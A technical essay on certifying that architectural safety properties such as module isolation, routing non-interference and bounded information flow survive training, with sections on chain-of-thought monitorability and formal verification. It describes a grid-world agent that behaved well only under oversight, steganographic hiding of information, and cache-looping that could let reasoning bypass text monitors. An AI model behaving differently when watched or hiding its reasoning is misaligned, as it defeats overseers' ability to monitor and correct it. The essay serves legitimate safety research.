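# Certifying that an architectural safety property still holds after training

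## What is being certified, and how training can undermine it

An architectural safety property is one that a neural network should have because of how its designers laid it out, regardless of what it learns. For example, designers might include a module that an operator can remove, or a channel too narrow to carry more than a few bits. Certifying such a property means giving evidence that it still holds, and still serves its purpose, after training. Training can defeat that purpose without changing the layout, for instance by producing a network whose removable module holds nothing important.

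### Architecture, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. The architecture is the fixed part, which consists of the layers, the connections between them, the masks that block some connections, and the rules for routing data. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can do entirely different jobs.

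To train a network, its developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The program repeats this on fresh examples many thousands of times. Nothing in the formula refers to what a designer meant any part of the network to do. If two settings of the weights reach the same loss, one with all the knowledge of virology inside its own module and the other with that knowledge spread through the network, the loss does not favour the first over the second.

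Some alignment researchers want to control the inside of the network for this reason. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduces a method for choosing which weights each training example may change. The paper observes that developers train networks on inputs and outputs "without regard for their internal mechanisms". Those mechanisms determine how transparent a network is, whether it contains hazardous knowledge, and whether its goals carry over reliably to situations outside training. The paper argues that developers may not need to understand a whole network if they can control the few properties that are critical to safety.

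Their paper also gives a toy example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent in a five-by-five grid world had to reach diamond squares and avoid ghost squares. The reward could register a ghost only in some episodes, and the agent could observe which squares were under oversight. Trained on rewards alone, the agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts without it. Its good behaviour in the supervised episodes was no evidence of how it would behave in the rest.

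### Four properties

Isolation means that a given input, module or body of data has no effect on some part of the network or some set of weights. For example, a language model that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time should have isolation, because its prediction at one position must not depend on later tokens. If f(x, s) is the output, where x is the input that may influence it and s is the input that may not, isolation requires f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for all x, s and s′. When s is a secret, computer scientists call this condition non-interference.

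Sparsity means that most weights, or most activations (the intermediate values the network computes for an input), are exactly zero. A vector w of weights or activations is sparse if ‖w‖₀ ≤ k, where ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in w and k is much smaller than the length of w. A common example is the mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained models with 64 experts per layer, 6 of which (about 9%) were active for each token.

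A network is modular if it divides into parts that each do a distinct job and depend little on one another. For example, one half might read the left-hand digit of a pair while the other half reads the right-hand digit. The modularity of the wiring is easy to score. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) adapts a standard measure, Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the network were rewired at random. For two equal, densely wired modules with a fraction p of the possible connections between them, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Q is 0 when all the possible connections between the modules are present and ½ when none are.

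The division of labour is harder to score. The usual method is ablation, which means deleting or neutralising part of the network to see what changes. If the modules divide the labour, deleting module A should raise the loss on task A substantially and the loss on task B hardly at all. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this test and accounts for both the damage to the module's own task and the damage to other tasks.

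Bounded information flow means that no more than a stated number of bits, B, can pass from one place to another. If X is the input and Z is what crosses the boundary, then I(X; Z) ≤ B, where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. This bound holds whenever Z can take at most 2^B values. A concept bottleneck model, for example, is an image classifier that first predicts a list of readable attributes, such as wing colour, and then predicts the label from those alone. The bird dataset in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) has 112 yes/no attributes, so one list of answers carries at most 112 bits, whatever the model's weights are.

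The 112-bit limit applies to one sampled list. Park's model averages its prediction over many sampled lists, and the average varies with the underlying probabilities, so the limit does not carry over to the final output. Park bases the conclusion that the model does not leak on experiments rather than a bound.

### Three claims about one module

Suppose a developer wants all of a language model's virology knowledge to sit in a module that an operator can switch off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built such a model, which they call GRAM. It has about 800 million weights in its main body, and extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Where an ordinary model would have a single block, each layer computes

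h′ = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the input, E₁ is a core that always runs, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is a switch that is either 0 or 1.

The structural claim is that a module contributes nothing when its switch is 0. It holds by construction for every setting of the weights, because anything times zero is zero. The functional claim is that the constraint achieves its purpose, so that with the module off, the model is no better at virology than one that never trained on virology papers. The persistence claim is that the functional claim still holds after further training or other changes to the weights.

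Multiplication by zero guarantees only the structural claim. The core also learns during training, and Roland and colleagues deliberately let about half of the virology batches update it because this makes the model more capable. How much virology ends up in the core therefore depends on the trained weights and can only be determined by measurement.

In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, the structural claim held but the functional claim largely failed. They withheld the subject labels from half the training data and tested a rival to GRAM in which each subject has its own removable adapter (a small set of add-on weights) on top of a frozen core. Unlabelled virology papers went into the core along with everything else, so much of the knowledge remained when the adapters were removed. Roland and colleagues score removal by a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training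 after which it had reached the same loss as the model with the subject removed. A score of 1 means that removal achieved nothing, and 0 is out of reach in practice because general skill with language also lowers the loss on virology papers. With all the adapters off, the average score on the removed subjects was 0.85, against 0.60 for GRAM.

Cloud and colleagues found a more extreme case in a small language model trained on children's stories. The forget data, meaning the data whose content should be removable, were stories that mention trees or forests. They used an earlier design called DEMix to give these stories their own expert, then deleted that expert. Unless every one of these stories was labeled, the model predicted forest stories better after the deletion than before.

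The functional claim can also hold while the persistence claim fails. With complete labels, RMU, which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted material, raised the loss on forest stories the most. Most of this effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues retrained the model on 64 forest stories.

### Three ways to lose a property

Sometimes a design contains an information path that nobody noticed. Mixture-of-experts models need to spread work evenly across their experts, and one popular rule, expert choice, does this by giving each expert the tokens that score highest for it. Finding those tokens requires comparing all the tokens in a passage, so whether an early token goes to a certain expert depends on later tokens that the model has yet to predict. The router can therefore leak information about later tokens even when the mask that blocks attention to them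 works correctly.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much information about later tokens could leak through expert-choice routing. With N experts, K of them active per token on average, and R = K/N, the assignments in one layer can carry more than K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token. For 16 experts, 2 active and 9 layers, the total is about 50 bits per token, while 15 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 32,000. To test whether training used this capacity, they had the experts choose within chunks of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, which makes the leak easier to exploit. The loss fell abnormally, by about 10%, and shuffling the tokens before the selection removed the drop.

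In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevent later tokens from influencing routing by comparing each token's score with a slowly moving threshold, so that no other token in the passage affects the decision. However, their training runs use expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, while the threshold settles. The finished routing rule therefore isolates each token from later ones, but the weights were partly trained without that isolation.

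Ordinary implementation choices can also create unnoticed paths. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) traces a convolutional network's access to absolute position to zero padding, the border of zeros that engineers routinely add around the image. This access is easy to miss because the network slides the same small filter across the whole image. Training software can create a path too. To save memory, programs often add up the gradients from several small batches before they change any weights. Roland and colleagues point out that if those batches belong to different modules, the sum mixes them, and a module receives updates from data that should never have reached it. They describe a procedure that keeps the contributions apart.

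In other cases the design has no gap, but training produces another route that obeys the rule. The "soft" version of a concept bottleneck passes on probabilities such as 0.83 instead of yes or no, and the exact value can carry information unrelated to the attribute. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines this kind of leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true attribute, Ĉ is the network's representation of it and Y is the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates it on artificial data whose attributes reveal nothing about the label. A soft bottleneck still classified the data accurately, but with yes/no values accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected for such attributes.

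Sources disagree about whether restricting concepts to yes/no values prevents leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that such a bottleneck cannot leak, by definition, while *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain whatever form the concepts take. The answer depends largely on how the network is trained. The 2025 paper assumes that it learns the concepts separately from the label, so training has no reason to encode label information in them. Yes/no values alone limit how many bits the concepts carry, but not what those bits mean.

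*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports a similar evasion in a pair of networks. One turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. The loss penalised any difference between the original photograph and its reconstruction. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction even though the map showed plain grey there. The first network had learned to encode the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

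Modular wiring can fail in the same way without any hidden code. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) gave two modules a digit each and a joint task that required them to exchange roughly one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. Even at Q above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the modules specialised only weakly. Each module had 25 neurons, so the threshold may not transfer to large models, but the result clearly shows that modular structure does not guarantee specialised function.

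Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of attributes is incomplete, as it usually is, an accurate model needs some leakage, and that users can still usefully correct such a model's attributes. That seems right for a bird classifier, but it doesn't help someone who needs virology to be absent. This is one reason a certificate has to state the purpose as well as the constraint.

Finally, later training can undo the result by adding the knowledge to the core while the switch on the virology module stays at 0. Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories by briefly fine-tuning each model on the topics it was meant to lack. For MaxEnt, a method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted material, the compute ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery. For GRAM it rose from 0.77 to 0.86. But it also rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for models that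 had never seen the topics, because fine-tuning can teach new knowledge as well as recover hidden knowledge. A claim that the property persists therefore requires comparison with such a model. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that usually follow pretraining would strengthen GRAM's separation or erode it.

### What a certificate must state

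A certificate has to state the claim, the weights and inputs it covers, the assumptions behind it, and the evidence. For the virology module, the claim might be that with the switch at 0, the loss on virology papers is at least as high as that of a model trained without them. The claim would cover one file of weights and one collection of papers. The assumptions would include that the software sets the switch to 0 and that nobody retrains the model. The evidence would be measured losses.

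Coverage is where certificates differ most. Write θ* for the weights that training actually produced.

| Kind of statement | Weights | Inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| By construction | every θ | every x | With its switch at 0, the module adds nothing |
| Proved for the trained network | θ* only | every x in a region R | For all inputs within stated limits, the module's output stays below a stated size |
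| Tested | θ* only | x₁, …, xₙ | The loss on 1,000 unseen virology papers is high |

A statement about every θ still holds after any amount of retraining, as long as the architecture stays the same. But it can refer only to what the architecture fixes, which does not include where knowledge of virology is stored. A statement about θ* can concern behaviour, but strictly speaking it no longer applies once any weight changes.

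A certificate should also specify which inputs it covers. A proof over a region of inputs holds for every input in that region but guarantees nothing outside it. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried. If those inputs were drawn at random from some source, n tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on further draws from that source is below about 3/n. This bound does not apply to inputs that an adversary picks.

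A persistence claim must cover the weights that someone could reach from θ* with a stated amount of further training, which is more than θ* alone but less than every θ. In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues set that amount at 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens. They describe an adversary with this budget as limited, and expect that a much larger budget would produce part of the capability even in a model that had never been trained on the data.

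## Proofs from the architecture that hold for any weights

A proof that holds for every setting of the weights can rely only on the layout of the network. This layout is naturally described by a computation graph. Each node is a value that the program computes, and an arrow runs from node a to node b when the program uses a to compute b. The weights are fixed numbers inside the nodes. If no chain of arrows leads from an input s to an output y, y cannot depend on s, whatever the weights are.

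If no path in the computation graph leads from s to y, changing s cannot change y. A node is clean if no path reaches it from s. Every input to a clean node is also clean, because any path from s to the input would continue to the node. Each clean node applies a fixed function to its inputs, so it can change only if one of them changes. By induction over the nodes in the order the program computes them, no clean node changes when s does, and y is clean. The proof holds whatever functions the nodes apply, so training cannot invalidate it. The property can be checked by searching the graph, without running the network.

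A path from s to y means only that s might affect y for some weights. The weights along the path could be zero, or the effects of two paths could cancel.

### The causal mask

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector hᵢ for each position i in the text and updates all the vectors layer by layer. In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. From each vector it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then

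sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where d is the length of the query and oᵢ is what position i receives. As it stands, every position reads from every other. The causal mask sets sᵢⱼ to −∞ whenever j is later than i. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the later positions vanish from the sum for oᵢ and also from the denominator of aᵢⱼ.

If a programmer computed the attention weights first and set the unwanted ones to zero afterwards, the later tokens would still contribute to the softmax denominator. They would then affect the size of the remaining weights, and information would leak even though position i never receives a later token's value.

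With the mask in the right place, the proof is by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, hᵢ encodes only token i. If each hⱼ depends only on tokens 1 to j after some layer, then in the next layer position i combines vectors only from positions up to i, so the result depends only on tokens 1 to i. Each position is therefore independent of later tokens after every layer, for any queries, keys and values that training might produce, which is non-interference with the later tokens treated as the secret.

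The proof uses real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, in which zero times infinity is an error value rather than zero. If the value vector at a later position overflowed, the error could spread to earlier positions through a masked connection. A careful certificate would also assume that all values stay finite.

### Paths across tokens and across the batch

Expert-choice routing invalidates this proof even if the mask is unchanged, because it adds arrows to the graph from later tokens to the routing of earlier ones. A proof that covered only the attention layers would be correct for those layers, but the property would not hold for the whole model.

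Wang and colleagues derive their leakage formula by counting assignments. In a passage of T tokens, each of a layer's N experts picks RT of them, where R = K/N is the share of experts active per token. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient C(T, RT), and for N experts it is C(T, RT)ᴺ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the capacity in bits per token. Since C(T, RT) is larger than ((1 − R)/R)^(RT),

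capacity per layer > N · R · log₂((1 − R)/R) = K log₂((1 − R)/R)

For 16 experts with 2 active, this is 2 × log₂7, or about 5.6 bits per layer, which gives the total of about 50 bits over nine layers. The formula understates the capacity. For long passages, the exact count approaches 8.7 bits per layer, or about 78 bits over all nine.

A trained model may not use a forbidden path that its architecture allows. When Wang and colleagues varied the chunk size in a model with 2 billion weights, the abnormal 10% drop in loss appeared with chunks of 512 tokens but not with 2,048 or 8,192, although the forbidden path was present at all three sizes. Checking only for suspicious losses would have missed the path at the two larger sizes, while searching the full graph would have found it at all three.

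At the largest setting, a chunk of 8,192 tokens also spans four unrelated training passages, so the words in one passage can affect which expert handles a token in another. If a company processed its customers' texts in such chunks, one customer's text could alter another's output. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, also lets examples affect each other during training, because it rescales each one using statistics of the whole batch.

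The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is a router that adds a bias to each expert's score. After every batch, the router slightly lowers the bias if the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underused. It uses only counts from earlier batches, because counts from the current sequence would again leak information about later tokens. The graph for an isolation proof therefore has to include every operation that mixes tokens or examples, along with anything the program stores and reads back later.

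### How many bits a channel can carry

Often a path has to exist because the two sides need to communicate. The architecture can still limit how much gets through. Let X be the information on one side and Z the message that crosses, and suppose Z can take |Z| different values. Then

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂|Z|

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, its average information content in bits, and H(Z|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. The first inequality holds because H(Z|X) cannot be negative. The second holds because H(Z) is the average of log₂(1/p(z)), and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, which here is log₂|Z|. Nothing the receiver computes from Z can contain more information about X than Z does, so the limit also applies to everything computed downstream, as long as there is no other path from X to the receiver.

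The 112-bit limit on a list of bird attributes in a concept bottleneck model is an example of this bound. An ordinary activation vector is technically a discrete bottleneck too, but with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, its limit is 65,536 bits, which is far too high to rule anything out.

Adding noise is the other way to narrow a channel. Suppose the sender transmits a number S whose average square, its power, is at most P. The channel adds Gaussian noise of variance σ², independent of S, and the receiver gets Z = S + noise. For continuous quantities the entropy h plays the part of H, and

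I(S; Z) = h(Z) − h(noise) ≤ ½log₂(2πe(P + σ²)) − ½log₂(2πeσ²) = ½log₂(1 + P/σ²)

The inequality holds because the variance of Z is at most P + σ² and a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance. When P/σ² = 3, the limit is ½log₂4 = 1 bit. For a vector with d entries, each with its own noise and the same power limit, the limit is d times as large.

This bound holds for any weights only if the weights cannot change P or σ. If the sender's last layer can grow freely, training can make the signal so large that the noise no longer matters, so the architecture has to rescale or clip the signal. The noise level must be a constant, not a learned parameter. The noise must also stay on after training and be unpredictable to the receiver, which could otherwise subtract it.

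A correct bound can still be too loose to be useful. A limit of one bit per entry over 4,096 entries allows 4,096 bits for each token processed, enough to specify about 270 tokens at 15 bits each. Capacity also adds up across messages, so nine 15-bit messages can carry a 128-bit encryption key that would not fit in one. For some purposes, even a single bit is too much. The grid-world agent that avoided ghosts only under oversight needed one bit to tell whether it was being overseen.

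Limits on averages also allow rare, strong signals. Under a limit or penalty on average power, a sender can stay silent on nearly every input and transmit a very strong signal on one in a million. The receiver then learns a great deal on that one input, although the average information is tiny. Clipping each signal separately prevents this.

### Constraints on the weights themselves

Some guarantees come from restricting the values that weights can take. Suppose a network turns several warning signals into a risk score, and its designers want the score never to fall when a signal rises. They can let training adjust unrestricted numbers V, use W = exp(V) as the weights, and choose activation functions that never decrease. Every weight is then positive, so raising an input never lowers any sum, any activation or the score. This holds whatever values gradient descent gives V.

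This constraint narrows the range of functions the network can represent. If every layer uses the common activation max(0, z), the network can represent only convex functions, so a score that has started to climb can never level off. The guarantee also falls short of the designers' purpose. Because exp(V) can be almost zero, a network whose score barely responds to a warning signal still satisfies the guarantee.

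A function f has Lipschitz bound K if its output changes by at most K times as much as its input, that is, if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂. Multiplying by a matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The bounds of layers in sequence multiply, so ten layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 1,024.

Lipschitz bounds are harder to guarantee for transformers. Each layer normally computes x + block(x), so even if the block has a bound of 1, the sum has a bound of 2, and the network's bound doubles with every layer. Standard attention has no finite bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed both in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. In a network of N layers, they replaced the sum with the weighted average ((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x), and they divided the attention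 scores by d instead of √d. They also removed the layers that normalise activations and, after every training step, limited the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen maximum.

Transformers with 145 million weights were trained on internet text and compared with a well-tuned ordinary model. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens in unseen text that the model predicts correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
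|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Limiting the sensitivity bound to 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. The model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is proven but too large to be useful. Its real sensitivity is probably far lower, judging by its small activations. The calculation multiplies the worst cases of all the layers together, and a single input is unlikely to trigger every one.

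Small networks lost less accuracy when their bounds were kept low. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary classifier with a bound of 7,618.8 and was more robust to deliberate tampering with the images. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

Even a bound of 10 gives limited protection for text, because swapping one word can change the input a lot. The word vectors in the 145-million-weight models have a norm of at most 1, so a swap can move the input by up to 2 and the output scores by up to 20. Changing the gap between two words' scores by 5 changes their relative odds by a factor of about 150.

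The bound in these experiments comes from the training procedure, which corrects the weights after each step. Fine-tuning the model without that correction could break the bound. If a layer instead divided its weight matrix by the matrix's spectral norm each time it ran, the bound would hold for any stored weights.

### A theorem about composition

Restricting how the parts of a network combine can produce richer guarantees. Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, builds networks that turn a sequence of symbols into a path through space. With two obstacles, for example, the symbol a might stand for a loop around the first and b for a loop around the second. The theorem is that

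D(w₁ · w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂)

for all sequences w₁ and w₂ and every value of the weights, where D is the network, the dot joins two sequences and ⊕ joins two paths end to end. A network that obeys this rule handles long sequences by the same procedure as short ones.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the architecture. A separate small network draws the loop for each symbol, and the program appends the loops to a list without using any weights. In graph terms, no path leads from w₂ to the part of the output that belongs to w₁, so the theorem is also an isolation result. It guarantees how the loops fit together but not their exact shapes, which depend on training.

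Sargsyan also proves, in the paper's second theorem, that softmax attention cannot both obey the joining rule and respect equivalences between sequences, whatever its weights. For example, the sequences ab and ba have the same meaning on a torus, the surface of a ring. The informal explanation is that attention computes different keys for ab and ba and so produces different outputs. However, Sargsyan's own design does not produce identical outputs for them either. It respects the equivalence in the weaker sense that one path can bend continuously into the other, so the informal explanation applies a stricter standard to attention than to that design.

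Sargsyan checked both theorems with a proof assistant. In experiments on three simple spaces, the new design outperformed the alternatives by a factor of 2 to 10. The equivalence is less trivial on one of these spaces, the Klein bottle, where the network had to learn the continuous bending. Learning it closed a 46% gap in error on sequences that use the equivalence.

### Symmetry in a layer and in a network

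Shift equivariance in image networks is the best-known case of a property that is provable for a layer but absent from the trained network. A function is equivariant to shifts if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. A convolutional layer has this property whatever filter it learns. In one dimension, it computes yᵢ = Σₖ wₖxᵢ₊ₖ. If the input is shifted by one pixel, so that x′ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁, the new output is Σₖ wₖxᵢ₊ₖ₋₁, which equals yᵢ₋₁ for any weights w.

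The proof doesn't cover the edges of the image, where zero padding gives the network access to absolute position. It covers only shifts by whole pixels, and only the convolution itself. Most convolutional networks also shrink the image, often by keeping every second pixel. If a row alternates between white and black pixels, keeping every second one gives pure white, but after a shift of one pixel it gives pure black. Engineers call this aliasing, where detail too fine for the new grid reappears as a false coarse pattern.

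In 2022, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how far real networks depart from the ideal. Let Tₜ be a shift by a distance t. They shift the input, run the network, shift the output back, and take the rate of change as t passes through zero:

𝓛f(x) = d/dt [Tₜ⁻¹ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

This Lie derivative is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. The local equivariance error is the derivative's squared size, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs. Because t is continuous, the measure picks up errors from shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which tests with whole-pixel shifts can miss. The Lie derivative also obeys the chain rule, so one can add up the layers' contributions.

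Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error in hundreds of trained image models. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from the layers that shrink the image and from the activation functions. Activation functions put sharp corners into smooth patterns, and these corners contain finer detail than the pixel grid can hold, which causes aliasing. In one standard network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, although the design targets only shifts. This suggests that aliasing is the common cause.

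They also found that vision transformers, which have no built-in shift symmetry, were often more equivariant after training than convolutional networks. Larger and more accurate models tended to have smaller errors whatever their architecture. A trained network can therefore lack a symmetry its designers intended or acquire one they never built in. No proof supports an acquired symmetry, and it may not survive retraining. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the measure to test whether a network behaves the same at different sampling frequencies.

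### Written reasoning as a bottleneck

One of the main hopes for monitoring language models is to read their chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. This hope also rests on a graph argument. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, and only a written token takes it from the last layer back to the first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text, where a monitor can read it.

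Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. They treat the whole computation, including the tokens that the model feeds back to itself, as one circuit of simple operations, and mark the nodes that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids the marked nodes. Since many circuits can compute the same function, the definition takes the shallowest one of reasonable size:

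Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The limit on size rules out a giant lookup table, which could replace almost any long calculation with a shallow one.

Finding the true minimum depth is generally intractable, but any valid circuit gives an upper bound, and a circuit that copies the network's layout gives a bound that holds for all weights. An operation on two numbers counts as one step. A sum of n numbers takes ⌈log₂n⌉ steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. For a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, for a depth of 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also released a program that computes a bound within seconds from the architecture alone, but its bounds are about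 28% higher than these figures.

The bound depends heavily on the architecture. For a transformer with L layers, activation vectors of length D and T tokens, it grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so longer texts increase it only slightly. Recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state from each token to the next, add a term proportional to T. If a model feeds its final activations back to itself instead of writing tokens, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of such steps. A memory of unreadable vectors that persists between queries removes the bound.

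Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, with d for the length of the activation vectors and S for the length of the text:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂d⌉ + ⌈log₂S⌉ + 17)

A model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If it took 1,000 reasoning steps in activations rather than text, its depth would exceed 5 million. Among open-source models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth is an imperfect measure of hidden reasoning. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, which counts a long series of tiny operations as fully as a series of large ones.

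As with expert choice, the bound holds only if the computation graph includes every path. Looped transformers run the same layers several times for each token, and multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops can underestimate the longest chain of unwritten computation. MBaert (2026) describes how this can happen in the forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*. Transformers store keys and values from earlier tokens in a cache. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has cache slots for only five, so the sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot. The first loop on the next token can then read what the sixth loop produced on the previous token and continue from there. Each token still gets ten loops, but the unwritten chain grows with every token, and the visible text could be filler.

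MBaert suspects something similar in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which did long arithmetic without written steps far better than other OpenAI models, though the arithmetic results cannot establish how Astra's cache works. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post objects that this figure could mean depth per token or depth over a whole answer, which is a fair question about any published depth figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition covers the whole computation and would count the extra path.

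The choice of which nodes count as readable is a second weak point, and it does not follow from the layout. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if pretraining first taught the model to produce it as natural language, the model has not gained new symbols without human meanings, and nobody has modified the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. Developers can check these conditions before training from the architecture, the training plan and the planned deployment. But text that gradually becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because developers could not check a rule that depended on legibility until they had the trained model. The result is a structural claim that long reasoning passes through tokens. It does not establish the functional claim that a monitor can understand those tokens,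 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can hide undetectable messages in ordinary-looking text.

DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps, passes vectors between those steps, which could make its reasoning unreadable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, partly because a component pushes the vectors towards ones that represent tokens. The paper warns that this result relies on such details and may not carry over to other models that reason in vectors.

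A depth limit also does not determine how much a model can accomplish within it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as pretraining makes models better at predicting text.

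## Formal verification of the trained weights

A graph argument cannot establish isolation when a path exists but its effects cancel. Take a small network with a public input p and a secret input s:

N(p, s) = ReLU(p + 0.02s) − 0.02·ReLU(s)

Here ReLU(z) is the activation function max(0, z). Two paths lead from the secret s to the output. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, neither ReLU changes the number it receives, so N = p + 0.02s − 0.02s = p. The secret has no effect, although all its weights are non-zero. It would have an effect if the second 0.02 were 0.03, so a proof of isolation has to use the actual weights. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs automatically.

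### Specifications and answers

A verifier takes a trained network f and a specification, made up of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. It must decide whether Q holds for f(x) whenever P holds for x. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". The network has five inputs, including distance and speed, and P limits each to an interval.

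The verifier may return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and anyone can check it by running the network. A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

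### Bounding the output

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It starts with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each input and calculates limits for every later value in turn. For a weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ + b, the lower limit uses lᵢ where the weight is positive and uᵢ where it is negative, and the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

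With p and s between 0 and 1, the first ReLU in the example lies between 0 and 1.02, and the subtracted term lies between 0 and 0.02. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds N between −0.02 and 1.02, while the true range is 0 to 1. These bounds are correct but loose because interval arithmetic does not account for both terms containing the same s. An output of −0.02 would need s to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

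Linear bound propagation keeps track of it by carrying formulas instead of numbers. If a ReLU's input z is never negative, the ReLU equals z, and if z is never positive, the ReLU equals 0. A neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u, so that either case can occur. The verifier then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The verifier starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only a linear formula in the inputs remains. Its largest and smallest values over a box of inputs are easy to calculate. In the example, both ReLUs are stable, so the method finds N = p exactly.

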